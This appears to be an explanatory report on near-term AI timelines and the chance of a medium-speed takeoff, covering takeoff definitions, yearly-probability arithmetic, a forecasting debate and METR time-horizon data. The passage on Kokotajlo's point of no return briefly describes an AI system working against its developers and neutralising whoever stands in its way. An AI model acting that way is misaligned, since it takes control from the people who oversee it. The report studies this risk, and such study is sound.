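# Near-term AI timelines and the possibility of a medium-speed takeoff

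## What do "timeline" and "takeoff" mean, and what is a medium-speed takeoff?

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of ability. An AI takeoff is the transition from AI that roughly matches human researchers to AI that far exceeds them. The two are linked because AI companies already use their models to help build the next ones. If AI comes to do most AI research, progress could speed up, and the transition could take far less time than the decades of work before it. Researchers have disagreed since at least 2007 about how long a takeoff would last. Some expect days, others expect decades, and some doubt there will be a takeoff. A medium-speed takeoff would last some months to a few years.

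A useful timeline gives a probability for each year, because a date alone, such as "2030", does not show whether the forecaster thinks the milestone is likely or merely possible by then. The single-year probability, or hazard, is the chance that the milestone arrives in a given year if it has not arrived earlier. For example, a 10% hazard for 2028 means that if the milestone has not arrived by the end of 2027, it has a 10% chance of arriving in 2028.

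A forecast can depend more on the choice of milestone than on anything else. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) loosely means AI that can do almost any cognitive task, but forecasters define it in different ways. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, cites a 2023 survey of AI researchers whose median forecasts were 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. A newspaper might call both milestones AGI, though the forecasts are 69 years apart. Definitions do not explain all of the disagreement. The review also finds that people with similar training who look at the same data and agree on terms still reach very different conclusions.

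### When, how long and how smoothly

A timeline specifies only when a milestone arrives, not how long the transition afterward takes or whether it is smooth. CeSIA's textbook chapter *Takeoff* makes the same distinctions, treating speed and continuity as separate properties of what happens after the milestone.

A takeoff is smooth, or continuous, if slightly weaker systems come before each new level of capability, however fast progress is. A discontinuity is a jump far ahead of the earlier trend. Researchers usually measure its size by how many years of past progress it achieves at once. If scores on a test had risen by two points a year and one new model added twenty, the jump would count as ten years. *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff*, which catalogues rival usages, points out a weakness in this measure: the result depends on which past period is used for the trend. Someone who extrapolated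 from the progress of the 1700s would have badly underestimated the 1800s, even though industrialisation passed through many intermediate stages.

In a post on Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who forecasts AI progress, supposes that by mid-2028 AI can do all the intellectual work of scientists and engineers in fields such as batteries, materials and robotics. She then asks how many years of progress, at the old human pace, those fields would make in each calendar year. People who agree on the 2028 date could still answer differently. Some expect a fast takeoff, in which automated AI research sets off a software intelligence explosion, a self-sustaining acceleration of AI progress with hardware and human staff held fixed. Within months, AI would be able to produce technologies that would have taken people centuries. Others expect a slower takeoff that lasts years, because the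 feedback loop also needs machines to do the physical work behind AI, including making chips. Cotra suspects that most sceptics of extreme risk expect neither, and think automated science would make research modestly faster or merely keep it from stagnating.

A long timeline can also be followed by a very fast takeoff. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters behind AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), suggests that if the key milestones are decades away, takeoff might be extremely fast because vast amounts of computing power will have accumulated by then.

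The speed of a takeoff is also separate from its smoothness. The blog Astral Codex Ten compares a takeoff of a few years to skiing down Mount Everest, where the slope is continuous but the descent is still fast and frightening. In Cotra's fast scenario, AI's cognitive abilities grow quickly but smoothly from 2026 to 2029, while physical technology barely improves for most of that time and then advances suddenly. People inside an AI company would describe those years very differently from people outside it. A long takeoff can also include jumps. For example, a new training method might bring five years' worth of progress in a week and then leave researchers stuck on the remaining problems for the next fifteen years.

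Some combinations are still more likely than others. Cotra thinks a slower takeoff probably goes with a later start. In the AI Futures Project's simulations, early arrival tends to go with fast takeoff, partly because some of the same assumptions drive both. Kokotajlo's point about accumulated computing power conflicts with his own group's model here, and he says he is unsure which is right. Loose definitions can also link early timelines to slower takeoff. Cotra observes that people who expect AGI within a year or two often mean a weaker version of it, and starting from a weaker version makes the path to superintelligence longer.

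### Definitions based on capability

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the best-known definition of takeoff speed in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He measures the clock time from a system of roughly human level to strong superintelligence, which he defines as "a level of intelligence vastly greater than contemporary humanity's combined intellectual wherewithal". A fast takeoff takes minutes, hours or days, a moderate takeoff months or years, and a slow takeoff decades or centuries. The categories differ in how much people could do in the time available. A takeoff lasting decades would let governments adapt and developers test successively stronger systems. If it took only hours, the outcome would depend almost entirely on what happens inside the project that got there first.

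The endpoints in Bostrom's definition are harder to observe than the clock time between them. AI overtakes people in some fields long before others, so there may be no single day when a system becomes "human-level". Tobias Baumann, whose proposal appears in *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff*, would therefore track how quickly autonomous AI systems' share of economic activity rises. Other critics would replace clock time with the amount of work needed to make the systems safe, which is closer to their concern but much harder to measure.

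Tom Davidson, in a 2023 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, measures an earlier period, which ends about where Bostrom's begins. He starts counting when AI could readily automate a fifth (20%) of cognitive tasks and stops when it could do the same for every one of them, weighting each task by its economic value in 2020. "Readily" means that organisations would find it profitable to make the necessary changes and could finish them within a year if they gave them priority. There must also be enough computing power to run AI in place of everyone who does the tasks. Davidson concedes that 20% is fairly arbitrary. One isolated success, such as automated driving, could be enough to reach a 5% threshold, and at 50% AI might already be transforming the economy. He chose this period because he thinks there is more disagreement about the progress from AI that is hugely valuable but still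 below human level to AI that has reached it. His median of about three years is therefore not directly comparable with Bostrom's "months or years", which refers to a different period.

AI Futures Project largely replaces the term AGI with a series of increasingly advanced milestones. It tests whether a system meets a milestone by imagining the system in the present day, so that the standard of comparison doesn't shift as AI changes the world. One component of these milestones is "research taste", which means skill at setting research directions, choosing experiments and learning from their results.

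| Milestone | Meaning | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Automated Coder (AC) | A leading company would sooner lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding | With 5% of the company's computing power and no human coders, the AI is as productive as the human coders would be without AI |
| Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) | A company would choose the AI over a team of the best human researchers working without AI | With 1% of the computing power, the AI has the research taste of a staff in which everyone is as good as the top researcher; it also passes the AC test |
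| Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) | The AI outdoes top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | With a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare, the AI could fully automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States, though not all at once |
| Artificial superintelligence (ASI) | The AI is much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks | The AI's lead over the best humans is twice their lead over the median professional |

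An AC would speed up writing software for experiments, but people would still decide which experiments to run. A SAR would make human researchers unnecessary for AI research. TED-AI extends the comparison with humans to expert work in general, though AI Futures Project cautions that its model translates research ability into general ability only very roughly.

Forecasters who expect the same events can seem to disagree sharply about the length of takeoff if they measure it differently. Suppose that AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks in January 2028, that an AC arrives in January 2029, that AI reaches human level across the board and passes the SAR test in January 2031, and that ASI follows in July 2031. Takeoff then lasts three years by Davidson's measure, two and a half years by the AC-to-ASI interval that AI Futures Project reports, and six months by Bostrom's measure.

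### World output as a yardstick

In his 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*, AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano defined takeoff speed by economic growth. Takeoff is slow if world output completes a doubling within some four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. It is fast if the one-year doubling happens without an earlier four-year doubling. If output never doubles within a year, there is no takeoff.

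A "slow" takeoff in this sense is still very fast. At 3% growth a year, output doubles in about 23 years. Doubling in four years requires the whole world economy to grow by nearly 19% a year, and the later one-year doubling requires 100%. The takeoff is called "slow" because a period of very fast growth gives advance notice of the even faster growth that follows.

Many past accelerations in economic growth were slow by Christiano's ratio. AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020) searched estimates of world output for any doubling that was not preceded by one taking at most four times as long. It found two apparent exceptions. Output doubled in 1,000 years between 4000 and 3000 BC, although it had never before doubled in as few as 4,000. The other exception, which is less certain because records are sparse, falls between 10,000 and 4000 BC and coincides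 with the beginning of agriculture. The industrial revolution counts as slow. This history gives some reason to expect that a slower doubling will come first again, though the argument rests on a handful of growth spurts, none of them driven by machines that do research.

Christiano's test also mixes speed with continuity. Suppose human output stays constant and AI output adds to it. If AI output triples every year, the first one-year doubling of the economy starts when AI output equals human output. The economy has grown by about 98% over the previous four years, just short of the doubling that would make takeoff slow, and a little ordinary growth in human output would make up the difference. If AI output grows tenfold every year, the first one-year doubling starts when AI output is only an eighth of human output. The economy has then grown by about 12% in four years, so the test classifies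 takeoff as fast, even though AI output follows an unbroken exponential curve in both cases.

Kokotajlo raised a more basic objection in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*. He argues that the most important date for planning is the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI. Faster growth and loss of control would each follow from their own set of AI capabilities, after their own delay. Without a reason to think that both the capabilities and the delays match, we should not expect the two events to coincide. People could lose control years before or after growth speeds up. Firms have to deploy a technology widely to raise world output, while an AI system working against its developers would only have to neutralise whoever stood in its way.

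Kokotajlo's historical example is European colonial expansion. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, yet world output was still roughly on its old trend, and growth picked up strongly only around 1850. He is right to warn against relying heavily on the analogy, because those conquests took centuries and set human societies against one another. But it does show that power can change hands on a large scale before any change appears in growth figures.

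Christiano was not persuaded, because he expects weaker AI to have nearly as much economic effect as the stronger AI that follows, and he thinks AI products can reach users far faster than earlier technologies did. Output would then rise in the months or years before control came into question. He and Kokotajlo differ mainly over how long firms need to turn a new model into output and how soon a substantially better model appears. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing proponent of abrupt takeoff, goes further than Kokotajlo and says in Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) that he expects output to stay on trend until the world suddenly ends.

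Kokotajlo would judge a takeoff by conditions before the first potential point of no return rather than by output. These conditions include whether there are warning incidents, how aware people are of the risk and how many actors have powerful AI. He accepts that they are much harder to score than a growth rate. Davidson considered a growth-based definition but decided against it as his main measure, because bottlenecks could delay the economic effects of even explosive progress. This report therefore uses "takeoff" to refer to capability, though output is still a good indicator of how much people outside the AI industry will have noticed.

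### The medium range

"Median-speed takeoff" is not a standard term. It can mean a takeoff of intermediate speed, or it can mean a takeoff of the median length in a forecaster's distribution, where the forecaster thinks the actual takeoff is equally likely to be shorter or longer. AI Futures Project uses "median takeoff" in this statistical sense when it compares its newer model with an older one. A forecaster's median takeoff could be two weeks, which is too fast to count as intermediate.

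The term "medium-speed" avoids the ambiguity. It is closest in meaning to Bostrom's "moderate" takeoff and AI researcher Ben Goertzel's "semi-hard takeoff." In a 2014 passage that Reducing Suffering reproduces, Goertzel calls a takeoff within five minutes unlikely. He expects AI to take a few years to go from slightly below human level to massively above it, with people and institutions involved along the way.

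A medium-speed takeoff here means one that lasts about six months to three years. This range is narrower than Bostrom's "months or years", which covers both eight weeks and eight years, even though the two would call for quite different preparations. Six months gives developers and officials some chance to study intermediate systems and change course. If takeoff lasts much longer than three years, ordinary law-making has a better chance of keeping up. Both limits are conventions, and a five-month takeoff would not differ sharply from a seven-month one. Takeoff begins with AI that roughly matches human researchers, such as a SAR, and ends with AI that far exceeds them, such as an ASI. Forecasts that use other start and end points need converting before anyone can compare them with this range. A two-year takeoff could consist of many small steps or two large leaps, and it would count as medium-speed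 either way.

### Measures of progress

A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%, where length is measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. A model with a 50% time horizon of two hours succeeds at about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours, even if the model itself finishes in minutes. For coding, AI Futures Project interprets the horizon to mean that it makes sense to use the model for tasks much shorter than its horizon and to hire a person for tasks much longer. Under that interpretation, an AI that outperformed people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon.

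The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research institute Epoch AI, combines results on many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one score per model, so a model that is better at mathematics and one that is better at programming can be placed on the same scale. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has its own version, the AECI. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes the AECI in its account of an outside review of the company.

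Uplift is how much more productive AI makes a worker or a team. If a researcher spends half her time on coding and AI makes the coding ten times faster, her uplift is about 1.8, because the other half of the job takes as long as before. In a note for the independent evaluation organisation METR, Kwa (2026) defines researcher uplift as the factor by which total effective output rises, and cautions that eight times as much code does not mean eight times as much research.

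AI-attributable acceleration is the factor by which AI's help has sped up overall AI progress compared with its earlier rate. If a company's models improve at twice the earlier rate, and half of the increase comes from AI's help and half from additional computing power, the AI-attributable acceleration is 1.5. This acceleration is smaller than the uplift of individual researchers, because progress also depends on experiments that use scarce chips and take time to run. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR gave little weight to employees' estimates of their own productivity, partly because individual gains do not equal acceleration across a company, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Faster progress can also have causes other than AI. Anthropic's Mythos model showed an unusually large gain in capability,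 and *Over eight months of progress in two* quotes the company as crediting the improvements it could identify to human research.

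## If progress is incremental, how can the chance for a single year be more than trivial?

Each new generation of AI models is usually somewhat better than the last. Sceptics of short timelines point out that OpenAI's GPT-4 was a moderate improvement on GPT-3.5, and that o3-mini, an early 2025 model that reasons at length before answering, was a moderate improvement on GPT-4. If next year's models are again only somewhat better, it seems strange to think there is a 5% or 10% chance that AI able to replace human researchers will arrive next year, since that would presumably take a large jump, and large jumps are rare.

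A small improvement can have a large consequence if it crosses an important threshold. Steady progress has to cross that threshold in some particular year, and that year's improvement can be as small as any other year's.

Computer chess is a simple case. ArnoldIT's *AI, Horses, and Chess Masters* (2026) quotes an essay by Andy Jones, who says chess programs have improved by about 50 Elo points a year since 1985. (The gap between two players' Elo ratings predicts their results.) Jones says a grandmaster in 2000 could expect to win 90% of games against a computer, and ten years later could expect to lose 90%. These figures don't quite match, because at 50 points a year, the Elo formula implies that the grandmaster's expected score would take about 15 years to fall from 90% to 10%. Even so, computers went from clearly worse than grandmasters to clearly better without any year of unusual progress.

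Chess programmers could measure how far a program was from matching a human player, because people and programs were rated on the same scale. Nobody knows how much better AI must become before it can do the work of human researchers. A forecaster therefore has to spread probability over many possible gaps, some of them small enough for one year's progress to close.

A forecast for a longer period also limits how low the average yearly chance can be. A 1% chance each year gives only about 11% over twelve years. For a milestone to be as likely as not within twelve years, the yearly chance must average nearly 6%. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026), Toby Ord, an Oxford researcher who criticises confidence in short timelines, gives transformative AI about a one in five chance of arriving within five years. He defines transformative AI as AI that could take over the world if its goals were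 wrong and that doubles the rate of scientific progress. That is a chance of more than 4% a year, though his median is 2038.

### A steady climb to an unknown threshold

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that AI capability, on some suitable scale, doubles exactly three times a year. A forecaster's best guess is that the milestone is seven doublings away. Her uncertainty follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a standard deviation of three, so she gives about a two-thirds chance that the number is between four and ten. Because AI hasn't reached the milestone yet, she rules out zero or fewer doublings and rescales the rest of the distribution.

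The milestone arrives in the first year if it needs three doublings or fewer. The distribution puts 9.1% of its probability at or below three doublings and 1.0% at or below zero. Rescaling to exclude values at or below zero gives a first-year chance of (0.091 − 0.010) / (1 − 0.010), or about 8%.

If the first year passes without the milestone, then reaching it must take more than three doublings. The chance that it takes no more than six, and so arrives in the second year, is then (0.369 − 0.091) / (1 − 0.091), or about 31%. If the second year also passes without it, the same calculation gives about 60% for the third. The median arrival time is about 2.3 years from the start. Capability grows at the same pace throughout, but the yearly chance rises because each year covers three doublings of the remaining distance.

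Next year's chance is substantial here only because the forecaster is very unsure where the threshold lies. If her standard deviation were one doubling instead of three, next year's chance would fall to about 1 in 30,000, while the third year's would be more than 80%. A sceptic who calls next year's chance trivial needs either similarly precise knowledge of where the threshold lies or a reason to think it is far away.

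Uncertainty about speed raises the near-term chance further. Suppose there is a one in four chance that progress runs at double the expected rate, or six doublings a year. At that rate the first year's chance would be about 36%, so the overall chance for the year rises from 8% to about 15%. Slower progress would lower the chance by less than faster progress would raise it. Halving the expected speed would cut the first year's chance by six percentage points, to about 2%, and even a complete halt would cut it by only eight, while doubling the speed would add 28.

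Steady progress is also compatible with a low chance. If the forecaster's best guess were that 30 doublings remained, with a standard deviation of 15, the chance in the first year would be just over 1% and the median would be about ten years away. Two people can therefore agree on every measurement of past progress but give different chances for next year because they disagree about how many doublings remain.

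Real milestones are less sharply defined than the one in this example. Ord compares AGI to a cloud on a mountainside, which hikers enter without being able to say at exactly which step. People may therefore disagree about which year AGI arrived, but that doesn't make its arrival any less likely.

### What an uneventful year teaches

The forecaster in the example should start to doubt the original guess of seven doublings if the milestone keeps failing to arrive. By the fourth year her distribution implies a chance of 81%, and by the fifth 92%.

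If a year passes without the milestone, a forecaster can use Bayes' rule to work out how much less likely short timelines have become. The rule reweights each hypothesis by how probable it made the outcome. Suppose the milestone has a 30% chance of arriving this year if timelines are short and a 2% chance if they are long. A forecaster who thinks the two hypotheses equally likely gives the milestone a 16% chance overall. The probability of the year passing without it is 70% if timelines are short and 98% if they are long. If that happens, her probability for short timelines falls from 50% to 0.35 / (0.35 + 0.49), or about 42%.

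The drop from 50% to 42% is small because even people who believed in short timelines thought the milestone probably wouldn't arrive this year. The forecaster should still update every time. If the milestone had arrived, she would have raised her probability of short timelines to about 94%. Someone who would raise it after an arrival but won't lower it after a quiet year will drift towards short timelines whether or not they are true. Small updates also add up. With the same yearly chances, the probability falls to 34% after two quiet years, 27% after three, and below 10% after seven.

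How much a miss should lower confidence in a view depends on how much probability its supporters gave to the years that have passed. If they gave a single year 90%, one miss takes the view from even odds to about 9%. If they gave three successive years 30%, 50% and 70%, three misses take it from even odds to about 10%. Anyone who wants to judge a forecaster by whether an event has happened on time therefore needs the yearly probabilities that the forecaster published beforehand. Ord expects many people in 2027 to judge without checking them. *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo co-wrote, was intended to illustrate how events might go, but the media widely reported it as a firm prediction for that year.

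The following table combines the steady climb with uncertainty about whether the threshold is near, as in the first example, or far away. In the far case, the milestone has a constant 2% chance of arriving each year. The forecaster starts by considering the two cases equally likely, and each row assumes that the milestone has not arrived in any earlier year.

| Year | Chance this year if the threshold is near | Probability that the threshold is near, at the start of the year | Overall chance this year |
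|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8% | 50% | 5% |
| 2 | 31% | 48% | 16% |
| 3 | 60% | 40% | 25% |
| 4 | 81% | 21% | 19% |
| 5 | 92% | 5% | 6% |

The overall chance of reaching the threshold in the next year rises for three years as capability gets closer to where the threshold might be. It then falls, because a threshold that still hasn't been reached is probably not near. A forecaster can therefore give the next year a higher chance if the threshold hasn't been reached after one year, and a lower chance if it hasn't been reached after four, without contradicting herself.

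A year also provides evidence besides whether the milestone arrives. *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?*, a LessWrong post from early 2025, lists signs that would precede AGI on a fast path. They include AI reasoning well about problems without clear right answers, AI agents working reliably for hours in open settings such as the internet, and at least one fundamentally new technique a year. Suppose that in a year without the milestone, signs like these have an 80% chance of appearing if timelines are short and a 30% chance if they are long. If the signs appear, the forecaster in the Bayesian example should raise her probability for short timelines from 50% to 66%, even though the milestone didn't arrive. If they don't, she should lower it to 17%.

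Forecasters can also estimate the chance without considering incremental progress at all. Tom Davidson did this deliberately in *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* (2021), published by Coefficient Giving (then Open Philanthropy). As Epoch AI's *Grokking semi-informative priors* explains, his approach treats each calendar year as a separate attempt to build AGI, with the same unknown chance of success each time. Under Laplace's rule of succession, the classic formula for this situation, the chance of success on the next attempt after n failures is 1 / (n + 2). If we count from 1956, when AI became a field of research, there had been 70 failures by the end of 2025, which gives a chance of about 1.4% for the next year. Davidson argues that the rule's starting chance of 50% is far too high for the first year of such an ambitious project, so he lets the forecaster choose a lower one. In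 a simple version of his method, a starting chance of 1% falls to about 0.6% after the same 70 failures.

In this method a quiet year always lowers the next year's chance, whereas in the climbing example a quiet year raised it. Readers of the LessWrong version, *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, argued over whether an equal chance every year makes sense. Some models of invention give every paper or patent the same odds of success, like a lottery ticket. One commenter replied that "success" in those models means having any impact at all, such as earning some citations, which a researcher today might manage about as often as one 30 years ago. Developing AGI is different because researchers build on earlier work, whereas a losing lottery ticket doesn't improve the next one's odds. Davidson's method is a good starting point for someone who sets aside everything known about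 current systems, but a poor guide once they can see that those systems are improving.

### Why steady gains can have late, steep effects

AI just above the threshold is barely better than AI just below it, but crossing the threshold could still change a lot in a single year because many tasks are complements, meaning that the work needs all of them and the slowest ones limit the whole. A sceptic would be right to expect little change that year if each automated task added its own separate share of output.

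Suppose a research project consists of 100 equally long tasks, all of them necessary, and AI does the automated ones in almost no time. When AI can do half of the tasks, the project goes twice as fast. If AI takes over another ten tasks every year, going from 50 to 60 raises the speed from 2 to 2.5 times the original, while going from 80 to 90 raises it from 5 to 10 times. Automating the last ten tasks removes the human limit, so only machines and physical processes still slow the project down. Computer scientists call this relationship Amdahl's law.

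The same law explains how AI could become impressive without changing much. In the slow scenario of *What Indicators Should We Watch*, AI excels at self-contained problems with checkable answers, but these are only part of a researcher's job, so the search for new breakthroughs goes only about twice as fast. By 2035, AI has had no world-changing effect. That scenario and a sudden acceleration can look alike while people still do the last tasks, so we can't tell from AI's modest effects so far which one we are in.

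Small gains in reliability can also greatly increase the share of long tasks a system completes. If a task has 100 steps and any mistake ruins it, a system that gets each step right 97% of the time finishes about 5% of such tasks. At 99% it finishes about 37%, and at 99.9% about 90%. Real systems can often notice and correct their mistakes, so their completion rate rises less steeply, but someone who looks only at finished work will still see little progress for a long time and then rapid progress.

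Steam power shows that the same steady improvement can affect substitutes and complements very differently. DeLong (2026), in *The Vibe-Horsing Coal-&-Steam Revolution of the 1700s*, puts the efficiency of steam engines at 0.5% around 1750, 2% by 1800, 10% by 1850 and 20% by 1900. Engines replaced horses as a source of power. But they needed coal, so each improvement made coal miners' work more valuable, until oil replaced coal. People who do the tasks that AI can't yet do may likewise become more valuable until it can do them too. Rising demand for human researchers would therefore be weak evidence that their replacement is far off.

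The list of tasks can also grow, which delays the steep part of the curve. In Robert Wiblin's interview *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), Ord recalls that mathematicians once spent about half their time on numerical calculations. Calculators automated that work, and software later automated most of the algebra, yet neither transformed the field. Mathematicians moved on to harder parts of the job. This fits Amdahl's law, since automating half of the work can at most double the pace. Even if AI seems to have nearly finished the list, there may be more work that nobody has thought to include.

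### Could the threshold be far away?

Someone can accept all of this arithmetic and still deny that current progress leads to the threshold. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Abram Demski, two researchers concerned with AI risk, disagreed on this point in *Do confident short timelines make sense?* (2025). At the start of their discussion, Demski gave a 50% to 60% probability that AI able to improve itself far beyond human level would exist by about 2030. Benson-Tilsen gave a less than 4% probability that the kind of work AI companies were doing would lead to AGI by then.

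Demski first argued from the trend that GPT-1 wrote at roughly the level of an elementary-school pupil in 2018, GPT-4 at the level of an undergraduate in 2023, and Claude 3 Opus at the level of a graduate student in 2024. He said it would be an odd coincidence if progress stopped right around human level. Benson-Tilsen answered that it would be no coincidence, because the models learn from text that people wrote. Demski accepted that this defeated the argument as he had put it, but replied that developers had already found ways around the limit. In 2022 they began training models on human judgements of which answers were better, and in 2024 on problems whose answers a computer can check, which lets a model improve beyond the examples people can write.

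Benson-Tilsen's own case is that general intelligence probably needs several algorithmic ideas that no one has had yet. Most researchers never have an idea of that kind, and a company can't produce them ten times as fast by giving its staff ten times as much free time. Since no one knows how many are missing, he would spread the probability of AGI over a long period. He compares extrapolating from current models to watching carriages go from one horse to two, four and eight, and concluding that a horse-drawn carriage will soon pull a skyscraper. Vehicles did become far more powerful, but only because people invented other kinds of engine.

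If he is right, the doublings in the example of the steady climb could continue for years without bringing AI to the threshold, because the missing ideas would have to come from a different line of research.

Demski compared AI progress to water rising behind a dam. The water was once less than an inch deep and is now several feet deep, but he and Benson-Tilsen disagree about the dam's height. Benson-Tilsen replied that the recent rise came from another dam upstream, which is now fully open, meaning that models have improved by absorbing a stock of human writing that developers can use only once. Demski thought the flood from the first dam could break a second, because even AI with no original ideas could combine all published AI research and turn researchers' ideas into working code. He gave the example of a professor whose design for an intelligent system would take generations of graduate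 students 30 years to build. If AI cut that to a few weeks, researchers could test many neglected ideas and have better ones sooner. Developers can also try again whenever an approach fails.

They also disagreed about how the chance would change from year to year. Benson-Tilsen noticed that Demski's yearly chance was high before 2030 and fell sharply afterwards, and asked why it didn't stay constant, like repeated draws from an urn in which one ball in ten is a winner. Demski answered that companies can't keep multiplying their spending on computing power much beyond 2028 to 2030, so progress would slow. If nothing dramatic had happened by then, he would also doubt that deep learning, the neural-network approach behind today's AI, could lead to superintelligence at all. Benson-Tilsen thought it more natural to expect that AI might need anywhere from a little more work to a great deal more,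 with no sharp break in between. The table above partly supports Demski, since the yearly chance there rises and then falls even though progress never slows. But it falls gradually, so a sharp drop would have to come from the end of the spending boom.

By the end of the exchange, Demski had lowered his probability to about 30%. Major new training methods had been arriving about once every two years, which left time for only one or two more before money for further scaling ran short. Benson-Tilsen still saw no good argument for a probability that high.

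Benson-Tilsen's estimate of less than 4% over about five years works out to less than 1% a year, so a very low single-year chance can be coherent. But he reaches it by arguing that essential ideas are missing. Gradual improvement in models alone wouldn't justify such a low estimate.

Benson-Tilsen has also made predictions, and misses should count against his view in the same way. In 2025 he expected that for the next few years language models probably wouldn't do insightful science on their own or devise many concepts that mathematicians find interesting. In the July 2026 interview, Ord says he is impressed by an AI system's disproof of Erdős's unit-distance conjecture, a well-known claim in geometry, because it connected two areas of mathematics that no one had known to be related. He adds that AI hasn't shown it can invent a new branch of mathematics, which he considers a greater achievement.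 The disproof is some evidence against Benson-Tilsen's view, though one proof is much less than the steady supply of new concepts that he doubted.

Ord shares much of this doubt about extrapolation. He points out that even if the time horizons METR measures keep growing exactly on trend, nobody knows how long a horizon AGI would need. AI has gone from poor to near-perfect scores on one benchmark after another, and there may be one more layer of ability to master, or ten. He concludes that forecasts should be broad. He thinks transformative AI within nine months is unlikely but can't rule it out, and his 80% interval for its arrival runs from about three years to more than a hundred.

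### Is AGI always a few years away?

Another common objection is that AGI always seems to be a few years away. This can happen without any error in reasoning. If the chance were 10% every year, the median arrival date would stay between six and seven years away until AGI arrived. Similarly, a radioactive atom's expected remaining life doesn't get shorter as the atom ages.

The objection becomes serious if forecasters never lower the 10%. If that yearly figure were right, twenty quiet years in a row would have only a 12% chance. Recently, however, the expected date has moved much closer instead of slipping by a year every year. According to *Broad Timelines*, the average forecast on Metaculus, a prediction website, fell from about 50 years until AGI to about five within a five-year period.

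Some forecasts appear to miss because readers confuse different kinds of date, such as the most likely year and the median. Ord uses the example of Kokotajlo's forecast for AI that at least matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Kokotajlo's most likely year was 2028, but he gave only a 27% chance of arrival by then, with a median of 2030 and an 80% interval from 2027 to some time after 2050. The most likely year comes before the median because AI can arrive decades late but can't arrive in the past. If 2028 passes without such a system, newspapers may report a failed prediction, even though Kokotajlo gave that outcome a 73% chance.

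The date to use for planning can be earlier than either. *AI Risk timelines* (Colbourn, 2026) argues that because AGI could cause human extinction, governments' deadline for preventing a catastrophe should be the year by which AGI has a 10% chance of arriving. Colbourn put that year at 2026, much earlier than most forecasters would, but people can accept the principle without sharing his estimate. In the first worked example, the chance of arrival reaches 10% after about 1.1 years, less than half the time to the median.

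No single date suits every kind of preparation. Ord imagines a town beside a volcano that some experts expect to erupt within a year and others only after ten. The mayor needs an evacuation plan immediately, but should also start building earthworks to divert the lava, since they will take longer but may still be ready in time. Likewise, a five-year AI safety project might lose 20% or even half of its expected value because AI could arrive before the project is finished. It would still be worth starting if it could do ten times as much good as anything that can be finished within a year.

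## How fast have AI capabilities grown from year to year?

On the two broadest measures, AI capabilities have grown at a fairly steady rate since early 2024, and faster than before. METR's time horizons doubled about every seven months from 2019 to early 2025, and more recently have doubled about every four months. The Epoch Capabilities Index used to rise by about 8 points a year and now rises by 14 or 15. AI companies' records of their own research work suggest much lower abilities and, on some readings, much slower growth.

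### How METR measures a time horizon

According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR begins by timing hired professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, who have about five years' experience on average. They generally work with the same instructions and tools as the AI. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, so if one person takes an hour and another takes four, the task counts as two hours long. Where METR has no reliable timings, it uses estimates. The shortest tasks, such as answering a factual question about a programming language, take a few seconds. One of the longest, repairing the control software of a four-wheeled robot, takes about 30 hours, according to Timothy Lee's *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026).

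METR then runs a model several times on every task and fits a logistic (S-shaped) curve that relates the chance of success to the logarithm of the task's length. One way to write the curve is

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^s)

where t is the time a person needs, h is the model's 50% horizon and s is how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is 50%. For an 80% chance, (t / h)^s has to be a quarter. If s is 0.6, that happens when the task is about a tenth as long as the 50% horizon. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 fits this case closely, since METR's estimates for it are about 12 hours at 50% and 70 minutes at 80%.

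GPT-5's success varies a lot between tasks of the same length, which the smooth curve doesn't show. METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of its tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

### The growth of time horizons

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) introduced a larger set of 228 tasks, which is the basis for the following estimates.

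| Model | Release | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | early 2026 | at least 16 hours |

The first three values come from METR's table of January 2026. In March, METR corrected a mistake in its statistical model, and the correction lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and those of earlier models by less (METR, *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, 2026). The estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, for example, fell from about 14.5 hours to 12. The correction has little effect on the trend, because at the fastest rate METR has reported, horizons double about eight times in two years, and a 20% cut at the end removes only a third of one doubling.

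The choice of period matters much more. METR's January figures give these doubling times:

| Period | Doubling time | Growth in one year |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 7 times |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 17 times |

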